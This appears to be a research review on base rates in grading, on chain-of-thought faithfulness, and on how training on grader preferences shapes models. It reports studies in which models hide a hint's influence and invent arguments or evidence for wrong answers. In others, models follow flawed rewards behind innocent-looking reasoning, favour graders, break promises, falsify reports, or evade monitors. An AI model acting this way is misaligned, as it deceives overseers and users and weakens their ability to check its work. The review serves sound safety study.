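The experiment closest to a test of how graders treat base rates is about gender stereotypes. In 2019, Cao and colleagues told people that a man and a woman had both performed surgery, and that "Person X" had said the man was more likely to be a doctor. People rated this statement poorly, even though they had themselves used the ratio of men to women in a profession to answer similar problems.

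Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each model first estimated whether a man or a woman was the pilot in a crew of two, and the estimates reflected that most pilots are men. Each model then rated Person X's statement from 1 to 7 for intelligence, accuracy, fairness and justice. The median ratings were 3 to 4 from people, 2 from GPT-4o and 1 from Claude.

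There is a good defence of what Vitali and Banaji call the models' hypocrisy. In a separate problem about a doctor and a nurse, the models nearly always gave 0% as the share of nurses who perform surgery. If that is right, anyone who has performed surgery is certainly a doctor, whatever the base rate. The man and the woman are then equally likely to be doctors, and Person X is wrong. The defence is weaker for people, who thought that some nurses do perform surgery.

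The ratings also depend on social norms. People marked Person X down less for similar statements about butchers and firefighters, and did not mark X down significantly for ones about construction workers. So graders may penalise the use of a base rate because it seems unfair, which is a different problem from finding a story more convincing.

The most relevant test would ask graders to choose between a base-rate rationale and a causal story about the same case when the right probability is known. Apparently nobody has done this. Palta and colleagues tested persuasion without base rates, and Li and Rui tested base rates directly but didn't ask the models to grade reasoning. Tversky and Kahneman came close when they asked which of two arguments about Linda was more convincing, but neither argument used a base rate.

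The screening example shows how such an experiment could work. Graders would first give their own estimate of the chance that a patient with a positive test has the condition. They would then rate four rationales of similar length and confidence:

| | Concludes 9% (right) | Concludes 90% (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Story | A harmless protein in some healthy people also sets off the test, so the condition is probably not the cause | The condition left its marker in the patient's blood |
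| Count | Starts from the general population, where 1% have the condition | Starts from a specialist clinic, where about half have it |

A grader who likes stories would prefer the top row. One who rewards agreement would prefer whichever column is closer to their own first estimate, and one who rewards accuracy would prefer the left column even if their first estimate was 90%. The experiment would also need cases in which the details should outweigh the base rate, because otherwise a grader who always chose the lower number would look accurate. For AI graders, the conditions and figures would have to be new, so that they couldn't recall the answer.

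## Does the written reasoning show how the model reached its answer?

Suppose graders did prefer the count to the story in the screening example, and training on their choices taught a model to write counts. The model's answers would improve only if they depended on what it wrote. If the model had reached 90% before writing anything, it could still write a count to fit that number, by starting from a clinic where half the patients have the condition. Graders' choices could then keep improving the text without changing the inference. A reward model can't prevent this because, as Pan and colleagues point out, it scores only the text.

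Researchers mostly test this by changing the question or the written reasoning. Some plant a hint in the question and check whether the reasoning mentions it. Others edit the reasoning and check whether the answer changes.

### Planting a hint

Turpin and colleagues introduced the hint test in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. The usual version now has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
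2. Ask again, with a hint that points to a different answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether the reasoning in those cases mentions the hint.

Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) reports results for two models that reason at length before answering. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39%. For a more worrying kind of hint, in which the prompt stated that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer, the figures were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

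Anthropic then tested whether outcome rewards would help. The idea was that a model that relies more on its reasoning to solve hard problems might also report more of what influenced it. Researchers trained an earlier version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on difficult mathematics and coding problems. The share of hints it mentioned rose at first, by 63% of its starting level on one test set and 41% on another. It then levelled off at 28% on MMLU, a set of exam questions on many subjects, and 20% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Much more training didn't raise it further. (Outcome training may help at all partly because no reward model scores how the reasoning looks, as Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, suggest.)

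In another experiment, Anthropic rewarded the model for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The model learned to do so in over 99% of cases, but in most of the test scenarios it mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. It often made up an argument for the wrong answer instead. In Anthropic's example, the model answers a medical question about what increases cancer risk. The hint points to fish, and the model writes a long explanation of why fish is correct. Graders are vulnerable to this kind of text, since Palta and colleagues found in their experiment that arguments for wrong answers were about as persuasive as arguments for right ones.

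### The same answer to opposite questions

Models also fit their reasoning to an answer when the prompt contains no artificial hint. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, gave 15 models pairs of questions in which one answer had to be yes and the other no. One pair was about the Ajay River in India and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash denied that the river was south of the salt flat in 198 of 200 attempts, reasoning correctly that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern. But it also denied that the salt flat was south of the river in 126 of 200 attempts, arguing that places on different continents aren't south of each other in any meaningful sense.

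A grader would normally see only one of these rationales, and neither looks absurd by itself. The grader would need to see both to tell that the model wasn't applying a consistent rule.

Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair of questions as unfaithful only if the model got one right more often than the other by at least 50 percentage points. The model also had to lean towards yes or towards no on similar questions, and that lean had to favour the wrong answer on the question it did worse on. Among 4,834 pairs, the share that met these conditions ranged from 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning to 13% for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. For R1 it was 0.37%. So models that reason at length do show this fault, but rarely, at least on factual comparisons.

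A different wording might also lead a model to recall different facts, which would be an honest mistake. In most of the unfaithful pairs, the model did change its facts, for example by giving a film two different release dates. But for a typical model, the two answers in 18% of the unfaithful pairs used the same facts with different arguments, which faulty recall can't explain.

The researchers also found solutions to university competition problems that falsely described how the model had reached its answer. One problem asks for which whole numbers n the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has solutions in positive whole numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended reasoning, tried one set of numbers for n = 2, which failed. It then wrote that a "careful examination" had shown that there were no solutions for any n above 1, but the solution contained no such examination. In a separate conversation,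 the same model judged this step invalid. The final answer, n = 1, was still right. Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that written reasoning is more useful for finding reasons to distrust an answer than for confirming that it is sound.

### Nobody lists every reason

The blogger nostalgebraist objects to much of this research in *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* (2024). A decision can depend on a huge number of influences, and people don't know everything that influences their own decisions and would need far too many words to list it all. For this reason, nostalgebraist finds it strange to call a model's explanation unfaithful because it leaves something out.

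This is a good defence for leaving out minor influences. It works less well for the hint test, which includes only cases where the answer switched to the hinted one, because the omitted influence is then usually what changed the answer.

But people also leave out decisive influences when they explain their choices. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe a stall where 52 passers-by chose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but people preferred the one on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers suggested it, nearly everyone denied it.

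Nisbett and Wilson think that people explain their choices by naming whatever cause seems plausible, not by consulting a record of what happened in their minds. In another of their studies, students read an extract from a novel, with or without a passage about a baby's dirty crib. The passage made no detectable difference to how moving they found the extract. But 86% of those who read the passage thought it had made the extract more moving. Those who hadn't read it predicted much the same, so reading it gave people no better idea of its effect than guessing would have.

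If that is right, plausibility is a particularly poor test of such reports. The person explaining the choice and the person grading the explanation use the same common-sense theories of what influences people, so they will tend to agree even when both are wrong.

The stocking study is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Nisbett and Wilson admit that people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical reply, argues that the study concerns whether people know what caused a decision, which is different from being aware of making it. The comparison with models is also imperfect, because the shoppers explained a choice they had already made, whereas a model writes its chain of thought before its answer.

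### Reasoning that carries a hint without naming it

A hint could change the reasoning, and the reasoning could then change the answer, without the hint ever appearing in the text. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, tested for this by mixing questions and reasoning from different runs. Let x be the plain question and x_h the question with a hint. Let c be the reasoning the model wrote for the plain question and c_h the reasoning it wrote after seeing the hint, restricted to cases where c_h doesn't mention it. If p is the probability the model gives to the hinted answer, then

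direct effect = p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)  
effect through the reasoning = p(x, c_h) − p(x, c).

In the second line, the model receives the plain question and reasoning written under the hint's influence, but not the hint itself. If the hinted answer still becomes more likely, the hint must have affected the answer through the reasoning.

For the professor hint, this happened in all three small models tested first, on all three sets of questions. The hint's effect through the reasoning was often about as large as its direct effect. For hints that stated the answer in a line of data about the question, the direct effect was usually larger. Results for two bigger models were mixed, and in one the reasoning sometimes made the hinted answer less likely.

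Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many responses to the same question. With 16 tries, one of the small models mentioned the professor at least once in close to 90% of cases, but more tries hardly helped the small models mention the other kinds of hint. They conclude that failing to mention a hint often means the reasoning is incomplete, and doesn't by itself prove that it is unfaithful.

The hint test therefore measures whether the text reports an influence, not whether the model uses the text to reach its answer. A model can still reach its answer through a slanted argument that never mentions the professor. In that case, a grader who marks the argument down for its flaw may well change what the model concludes, even without knowing where the slant came from.

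### One model, several scores

Even deciding whether the reasoning acknowledges a hint is difficult. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, used three methods to classify the same 10,276 cases in which 12 models had switched to a hinted answer. A search for set phrases counted 74.4% as faithful. Adding a panel of three AI judges for the cases the search missed raised the figure to 82.6%. A separate judge, Claude Sonnet 4, assessed whether the hint served as a reason for the answer and counted 69.7% as faithful.

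For R1, the figure was 94.8% with the panel and 74.8% with Claude on the same text. Anthropic's figure for R1 was 39%. Some of the gap between 39% and 95% comes from differences between the two studies, which used different prompts and versions of R1, but the 20-point gap within Young's data comes entirely from the choice of classifier.

The classifiers disagreed most about hints that appealed to someone's opinion, where one method rated 97.3% of responses faithful and another rated 53.9%. A typical response notes that the professor suggested B, analyses the chemistry and also arrives at B. The panel counts this as faithful because it mentions the professor, while Claude counts it as unfaithful because it presents the chemistry as the reason. The mention does warn the reader, but the analysis is probably less independent than it looks, since the model gave a different answer without the hint.

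The choice of classifier can also change which model looks best. One model ranked first of 12 when the panel was the classifier and seventh when Claude was. Young had no human labels to check which method was more accurate. Anthropic's 25% and 39% are therefore best read as results under one strict definition. The plateau is more reliable because it comes from comparing the same model at different stages of training.

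### Explanations that predict behaviour

Another approach is to test whether a model's explanation helps predict its answers to similar questions. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) had 18 models answer questions such as whether a described patient has heart disease, and explain their answers. Other models then predicted each model's answer about a similar patient who differed in at most two features, once without the explanation and once with it.

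The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If predictions of a model's behavior are right 70% of the time without its explanation and 80% with it, the explanation has improved accuracy by 10 of a possible 30 percentage points, or a third. Predicting first without the explanation avoids crediting it when the model merely does what everyone expected.

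Explanations from all 18 models helped the predictors, with gains from 11% to 37%. The results were similar when the predictors read the chain of thought instead of an explanation written for users. This is good evidence that such text is informative.

Most of the gain would have come from any capable model's account of why someone might give the same answer, rather than from the model's knowledge of itself. When Mayne and colleagues swapped in explanations by unrelated models that had given the same answer, the gains were 28% to 33%, compared with 30% to 36% for the models' own explanations. The advantage of the models' own explanations was consistent across five families of models, but it was only 2 to 4 points.

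Between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled every predictor. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it avoided active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved into the men. Its stated principle sounded reasonable, so a grader who saw only the first case would have had no reason to doubt it.

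### Cutting and editing the reasoning

Editing the reasoning tests more directly whether the answer depends on it. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut off each chain of thought after each sentence in turn and had the model answer from what was left. If the model gives the same answer with no reasoning, the reasoning probably didn't produce it. The reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra problems.

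They also planted mistakes in the model's reasoning. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so the answer is 0.3 × 0.24 = 7.2%. When they changed the 24% to 20%, the model went on to calculate 6%, which wasn't one of the options, and picked 4.67%.

At least for the model Lanham and colleagues tested, written reasoning seems to have helped because of its ordinary meaning. Accuracy didn't improve when they replaced the reasoning with rows of dots, so the benefit probably didn't come only from the extra computation involved in writing more text. The model also did about as well with a paraphrase, which suggests that it wasn't relying on a code hidden in the exact wording.

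Written reasoning that changes a model's answer doesn't always improve it. Answers depended on the reasoning more for a set of logic questions than for any other set except algebra, yet reasoning raised accuracy on the logic questions only from 42% to 43%.

Planting a mistake in a model's reasoning can also make the model look unfaithful when it has simply recognized the mistake. In nostalgebraist's analogy, a machine takes control of your voice and makes you say that everyone in France speaks Italian. It then lets you finish a sentence about the main language of Paris. If you say "French", you are right, but you fail the test because you have contradicted "your" reasoning. Some models point out the planted mistake and correct it, which would be hard to do if they were ignoring the text.

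The opposite error is possible too. *Why2Speak* (2026) found that tampering with the reasoning can change a model's behaviour mostly because the model depends on some reasoning being present, whatever its content. Rewarding a model for this kind of dependence didn't make its reasoning more faithful. Tests that only delete text therefore need a comparison with filler, such as the dots Lanham and colleagues used.

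### When the text does the work

Without any reasoning, the model in that 2023 study got 96% of the easiest science questions right, but only 28% of the algebra problems. This suggests that the written reasoning matters when the model can't get the answer without it. Jia and Mu (2026) tested this idea in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* with a small Google model, Gemma 2. They took problems the model had solved correctly, planted a mistake in one step of its solution, deleted everything after that step and had the model continue.

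| Questions | Model's usual accuracy | Planted mistake led to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| General knowledge | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The table alone doesn't show that difficulty was the cause, because the mistakes in school mathematics were wrong numbers or operations, while the others were wrong statements. But when Jia and Mu planted wrong statements in school mathematics, only 6.5% led to a wrong answer, compared with 64.5% of the numerical mistakes they planted in harder arithmetic.

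Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, found a similar pattern in much larger models without editing anything. They trained a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal activity, to predict the final answer at each point in the reasoning. They compared it with another model that could read only the text so far. On general-knowledge questions, the probe could often identify R1's answer near the start, long before the text gave it away. On graduate-level science questions, the two improved together. The average difference between their rates of improvement was 0.417 for general knowledge and 0.012 for science. (For a second model, GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so the contrast was weaker.)

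Stopping the reasoning once the probe was confident cut up to 80% of the text on general knowledge questions and 30% on science questions, with similar accuracy. Most of what the models wrote about the easier questions was therefore not needed for the answer. But not all of it was for show, since doubt and backtracking appeared almost only in responses where the probe's prediction also shifted.

The probe could also identify the answer earlier in larger models, so a small model may need written reasoning for a question that a larger one can answer without it. The effect of training is less clear. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) credits reinforcement learning with making answers depend on each step, while *RFEval* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning can make reasoning less faithful.

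Anthropic's models mentioned hints less often when the questions were harder, which seems to contradict all this. But a hint that gives away the answer is as easy to use on a hard question as on an easy one. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, varies the difficulty of the hints themselves. METR first reproduced Anthropic's result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then wrote 131 clues, such as an email that says the answer is the solution to a brainteaser plus 4. The questions were mathematics problems that the models had failed ten times out of ten and whose answers they couldn't easily guess, so a right answer meant that the model had used the clue.

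In 21,272 runs, the clue was too complicated for the model to use without writing out some reasoning. METR found only three of these in which the model might have neither shown its main steps nor mentioned the clue. METR's standard is looser than Anthropic's, since a model would pass if it wrote out the sum but claimed to have seen the numbers in a dream. It is arguably more useful for someone grading an inference, because it depends on whether the steps are there to check. METR's prompts also pushed the models to use the clues, which may have made them more open about doing so.

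METR also had an AI judge decide from the reasoning alone whether a model had used a clue. The judge flagged 99.3% of the runs in which the model had used one and cleared 96.2% of the runs in which it hadn't. It did about as well with clues so easy that models often didn't mention them. But if models used a clue in only one run in a hundred, about four in five of the runs the judge flagged would be false positives, for the same reason as in the screening example.

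Written reasoning is most likely to be part of the inference when a model has to carry intermediate results from one step to the next, as in algebra, long calculations and difficult science problems. It is more likely to be commentary when the model can recall the answer, recognise a familiar problem or take the answer from a hint. A model that has seen the famous version of the screening problem may already know that the answer is about 9%, but with new figures it will probably have to calculate the answer.

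It is harder to tell whether a forecast depends on the written reasoning. Forecasts are difficult to get right, but a model can give a probability for a missile test without working anything out, much as people did for Jack the engineer. Writing seems to change some such judgements, since the models in He's study were more often right about counter-intuitive findings when they reasoned first. Before grading anything, a developer could check by asking the model for the probability with and without written reasoning. If the probability hardly changes, rewarding the model for citing a base rate may only teach it to write one before the forecast it would have made anyway.

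## What does training on a grader's preferences select?

Training can turn graders' mild preference into near-constant behaviour in a model. Suppose graders choose one kind of rationale over another 65% of the time. A model trained on their choices could write the favoured kind 65% of the time, 78% of the time or almost always, depending on a single setting. A small example shows where these numbers come from and how they affect accuracy.

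### Three ways to forecast 100 cases

The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. A model has to forecast whether each of 100 companies will go bankrupt, and 10 of them do. Thirty of the cases include a vivid detail, the sudden resignation of the finance director. Six of those 30 companies go bankrupt, as do 4 of the other 70.

The resignation is real evidence. It appears in 60% of the bankruptcies (6 of 10) and 27% of the other cases (24 of 90), which gives a likelihood ratio of 2.25. It raises the chance of bankruptcy from 10% to 20%. The model can respond to it in three styles:

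| Style | Forecast after a resignation | Forecast otherwise | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| Story | 70% | 5% | 0.161 |
| Combined | 20% | 6% | 0.086 |

The story's score, for example, is

(6 × 0.3² + 24 × 0.7² + 4 × 0.95² + 66 × 0.05²) / 100 ≈ 0.161.

Nearly three quarters of that error comes from the 24 companies that survived a resignation. A jump from 10% to 70% would need a likelihood ratio of 21, but the ratio for a resignation is only 2.25. The base-rate style ignores the resignation, which adds very little error.

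Someone reading these forecasts one at a time might still prefer the story, for the same reasons the story about the positive test reads better than the count.

### From a 65% preference to a 99.8% share

Suppose that graders compare the story with the base-rate style and choose the story 65% of the time. In the standard reward model, a preference of 65% corresponds to a reward gap of

ln(0.65 / 0.35) ≈ 0.62.

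Developers usually combine this reward with a penalty for moving away from the starting model, because a model that only chases reward can drift into strange text that happens to score well. The usual penalty is a number b times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Let s be the share of responses that use the story style, and s₀ that share before training. If the model has only these two styles, and we count the base-rate style's reward as zero, training tries to maximise

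0.62 s − b [s ln(s / s₀) + (1 − s) ln((1 − s) / (1 − s₀))].

At the maximum, the slope with respect to s is zero, so

0.62 = b [ln(s / (1 − s)) − ln(s₀ / (1 − s₀))],

which is the same as

final odds of a story = starting odds × e^(0.62/b).

If the model starts from even odds and b is 1, the final odds are 0.65 to 0.35, so it writes stories exactly as often as the graders chose them. Setting b to 0.5 squares those odds, which raises the share of stories to 78%. Setting b to 0.1 raises them to the tenth power, and the share becomes 99.8%. With a penalty that weak, the model almost never uses the base-rate style, even though graders chose it more than a third of the time. The average Brier score rises from 0.125 before training to 0.145 at b = 0.5 and 0.161 at b = 0.1.

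Real training may stop well before it reaches this maximum, and the reward gap may not stay at 0.62. Pan and colleagues point out that as training continues, the model's text becomes less like the examples its reward model learned from, so the reward model has to extrapolate. Even a small change in wording can then change the score a lot. The example also assumes that the forecast follows from the written reasoning, which isn't always true.

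### When plausibility is a good guide

The result changes if the model can also write in the combined style. Suppose the graders still prefer the story to the base-rate style 65% of the time, but also prefer the combined style to the story 65% of the time. If the styles start with equal shares, training lowers the average Brier score from 0.112 to 0.102 at b = 0.5, and to 0.086 at b = 0.1. The graders' preference for stories does no lasting harm here because they prefer the combined style, which is the most accurate, even more.

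There is a general rule behind this. When b gets smaller, the average error changes at the rate

change in average error per unit of 1/b = covariance of reward and error,

where the covariance is taken across the styles the model currently writes, weighted by how often it writes them. If the styles with higher rewards have lower errors, the covariance is negative and more training improves accuracy. Grading for plausibility therefore helps when graders' preferences track accuracy among the styles the model can actually produce. Graders who would love the combined style can't reward it if the model never writes it.

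The covariance can also change sign during training. Suppose we add a third style that always predicts 50%, with a Brier score of 0.25, and graders prefer the base-rate style to it 90% of the time. If the three styles start with equal shares, the average error falls from 0.167 to 0.140 at b = 1, mainly because the 50% style nearly disappears. After that, the main shift is from the base-rate style to the story style, and the error climbs back to 0.161 by b = 0.1. The average reward rises throughout, so a developer who tracked only the reward would not notice that the error had started rising again.

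Apparently nobody has trained a model on graders' choices between stories and base rates and then scored its forecasts. Existing training experiments have measured things such as how often people approved of wrong answers, whether models were honest, and how much a model's reasoning showed readers about what the model was doing. They are evidence about parts of the mechanism in the example, but none measured how models use base rates.

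### More approval without more right answers

One prediction of the example is that approval can rise while accuracy doesn't. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with two small language models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). One model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The other wrote computer programs.

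For the questions, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models. One was trained on people's judgements of similar answers and arguments, and the other on the general preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' responses. For the programs, they imitated a hurried grader by rewarding any that passed the two simplest tests.

People then judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which was which. They had three minutes for each answer or ten for each program, and they earned more when they judged correctly.

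| Source of the reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgements of similar answers | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| General preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' actual correctness barely changed. With the first reward, the share of people's judgements that were wrong rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than chance. People were trying just as hard, since they used the full three minutes both times, and those judging programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work.

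Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for answers that were actually correct. These models got more answers right, and their mistakes misled people far less often. So the problem came from flaws in the reward, not from reinforcement learning itself.

Training also changed the arguments for wrong answers. Before training, they were often easy to dismiss, such as one that began by defending answer A and ended by defending answer B. After training, they were more consistent and their causal fallacies were subtler. The trained model also made up more convincing evidence. To defend a wrong answer about academic publishing, it invented quotations full of national spending figures, and one judge wrote that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct."

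That example suggests that the worry about stories also applies to numbers. A model trained by graders who are impressed by numbers will produce them, whether or not they are true. If developers told graders to reward base rates, a model might learn to invent them, and a grader with three minutes and no reference figures would have trouble telling invented base rates from real ones.

These models were small even for 2024, and graders with more time would catch more mistakes. The result for programs is less relevant here because the reward came from an incomplete test, not from anyone's sense of what was plausible. The results for questions are more relevant because two reward models learned from human judgements, and training with either one made wrong arguments more convincing.

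### Rewarding a response for leaving out its reason

Graders can also favour one explanation over another when the answers are identical. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans tested this with the hint experiment. They took questions on which a model had switched to the hinted answer, and sampled the model repeatedly until they had two responses with the same answer, one that admitted the hint's influence and one that didn't. They then asked GPT-4o to act as a reward model and score each response from 0 to 10 for how well it followed the user's instructions.

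Excluding ties, the response that hid the hint's influence won 63% of the time for a Gemini model, 67% for DeepSeek's R1 and 71% for a Qwen model. The paper's figures for four kinds of hint are mostly higher, from 65% to 100%, so the exact size of the preference is uncertain. An outcome reward would have scored the two responses equally.

Some of the prompts told the model not to let the hint influence it, so a response that admitted being influenced had arguably disobeyed. But the preference was just as clear for hints that came without such an instruction, including the professor's opinion. Chua and Evans suggest that a reward model is given only one response, which doesn't show that the model being graded switched its answer. Without that context, a confident paragraph about the subject seems more knowledgeable than "I should respect the professor's choice," which looks like a weak argument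 or a mistake.

Chua and Evans tested preferences but didn't train any model on the scores. They used GPT-4o as a substitute for the reward models that companies use, which outsiders can't examine. Their test provides the first half of the mechanism, a preference for the less faithful text that is about as strong as the preference in the bankruptcy example. It is still an inference that training would amplify this preference as the formula predicts.

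### Learning what the grader wants

In the bankruptcy example, training changes how often the model uses each style, and the model needn't know anything about graders. A capable model might instead learn that graders exist, form beliefs about what they like and act on those beliefs. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety research organisation, looked for this behaviour in OpenAI's model o3 (*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, 2026).

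They couldn't simply tell the model what its grader wanted, because models are often suspicious of claims in a prompt. They gave it the belief through further training instead, using made-up articles and textbooks that treated the claim as fact. One copy of the model learned that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way to write a loop in the programming language Python, while OpenAI's leadership prefers ordinary loops. A second copy learned the reverse. Both copies then wrote code, and the researchers calculated

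grader gap = share of comprehensions when the grader wants them and the leadership doesn't − share when the leadership wants them and the grader doesn't.

If neither party affects what the model writes, the gap is zero. If the model writes comprehensions 80% of the time in the first case and 30% in the second, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. The comparison uses two copies of the model with opposed beliefs, both trained on equal amounts of text about comprehensions, because training on a lot of such text might by itself make a model write more of them.

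Højmark and colleagues measured this at several stages of one training run, which aimed to improve o3's abilities and included no safety training. The model often followed the grader rather than users or developers, and the gap tended to grow as training went on. Gaps between other pairs of authorities, such as users and the leadership, stayed small. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), makes the slightly weaker claim that the upward trend held on some of the coding and alignment tasks.

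The effect extended to honesty. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain tool, then finds that it can't finish the task without it. What the model believed graders reward had little effect on whether the early version kept its promise, but a large effect on whether the late version did. A second test, on falsifying regulatory reports, gave the same result.

The researchers checked the measure on models whose tendencies they already knew. Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to exploit flaws in its rewards. That version had a grader gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version, which suggests that the measure works as intended.

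The trend comes from a single training run that rewarded ability, not plausible reasoning, so it doesn't show that plausibility grading is worse in this respect than other kinds of reward. But it does suggest a further problem with trying to fix the bias by choosing better graders. A model that acts on its beliefs about graders might use base rates when it expects a grader to like them, and write stories for everyone else. Good forecasts in an evaluation would then be weak evidence that the model forecasts well elsewhere.

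### A biased reward and innocent reasoning

A developer might at least be able to see that something had gone wrong by reading the chain of thought. That depends on monitorability, which is how well a reader of the reasoning can detect what the model is doing. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, tested how monitorability changes when the reward favours something other than the stated task. They rewarded only the final output, so no grader scored the reasoning.

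Researchers trained three models on three tasks, once with a correct reward and once with a flawed one. In the first task, the prompt set a word limit and the flawed reward went to responses that exceeded it. In the second, the model had to score two responses that people had liked equally, and the flawed reward went to scores that favoured Google's Gemini over Anthropic's Claude. In the third, the flawed reward went to programs that passed some tests but failed others.

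Models trained on the flawed rewards did what those rewards favoured 87% of the time on average, compared with 5% for models trained on the correct rewards. Another model read the task and the reasoning, but not the output, and tried to tell whether the first model was pursuing some other aim. It caught 18% of the cases. Some models reasoned about staying within the word limit and then wrote up to three times that many words. In some of the programming runs, the reasoning shrank to phrases such as "Output code".

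The scoring task is the most relevant because its model is a grader. It learned to favour Gemini almost every time, but its reasoning rarely mentioned which company had made which response. A stronger monitor didn't catch more cases. If an AI grader learned from biased human choices to prefer stories, its written justifications might look just as fair.

The innocent-looking reasoning sometimes affected the answer, though. In the word-limit task, some of it listed many topics to cover, which leads to a long answer. When Yan and Hewitt gave reasoning from the trained models to untrained ones, the untrained models broke the limit about as often as they did with reasoning that openly stated the aim. Hints can similarly change a model's reasoning without appearing in it.

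Yan and Hewitt also found a partial remedy. They had another model compare high-reward and low-reward outputs and guess what was being rewarded. They then trained the models again, with this guess in the prompt for half of the attempts. The share of cases the monitor caught rose from 18% to 85%, but false alarms also increased. The models still followed the flawed reward 79% of the time, so the remedy mostly made the problem easier to detect. A developer could try the same comparison on graders' choices to find out whether the graders favour stories.

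All of this happened without any direct pressure on the reasoning. Researchers have also deliberately penalised models for what their reasoning reveals. Yan and Hewitt review several studies which found that this can make the reasoning harder to monitor.

### Graders that read the reasoning by accident

OpenAI says it aims to avoid putting strong optimisation pressure directly on chains of thought, and Anthropic has a similar policy for its monitoring. But both companies have found that graders were reading reasoning they weren't supposed to see.

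In an April 2026 risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had given the code that calculates rewards access to the chain of thought in about 8% of training episodes. In some cases, that code used a reward model that received the chain of thought as input. The error affected only office work, operating a computer through its screen, and a small set of science and engineering tasks. It also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic did not know whether the error had changed how Mythos Preview reasons.

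People have often repeated the 8% as if it applied to all three models, but later figures differ widely. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) put the share at 5.1% for Mythos Preview and 0.2% for Opus 4.6. Among newer models, it was 1.4% for Opus 4.7, 0.27% for Opus 4.8, and 2.7% for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes these figures in *Anthropic Risk Report*, calls them lower bounds. Anthropic admits that it had earlier believed it had fixed almost all the leaks and then found more.

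The evidence of harm is mixed. In one test, a model tries to carry out a secret side task while a monitor watches. In runs with long reasoning, Mythos Preview escaped notice about 3.8% of the time, while earlier models almost never did. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic now believes that the leak substantially damaged the model's monitorability, although it sees no sign that the reasoning became less faithful. These can both be true if the model became better at hiding a secret task but otherwise reasoned much as before. Mythos Preview was also much more capable than its predecessors, so it is hard to tell from this comparison alone how much of the change the leak caused.

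OpenAI found its own cases when it built a system to scan past training runs for this mistake. During training of GPT-5.4 Thinking, a grader that could read the reasoning had scored 1.5% of the trajectories (complete attempts at a task). OpenAI concluded that substantial harm was unlikely and asked outsiders to check the argument. Redwood Research did so in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*.

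OpenAI had two main pieces of evidence. Letting the grader see the reasoning made no easily measurable difference to the rewards it gave, and the models' scores on a set of monitorability tests stayed about the same during the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training without the mistake for a related model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and got the same monitorability score, but it didn't do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

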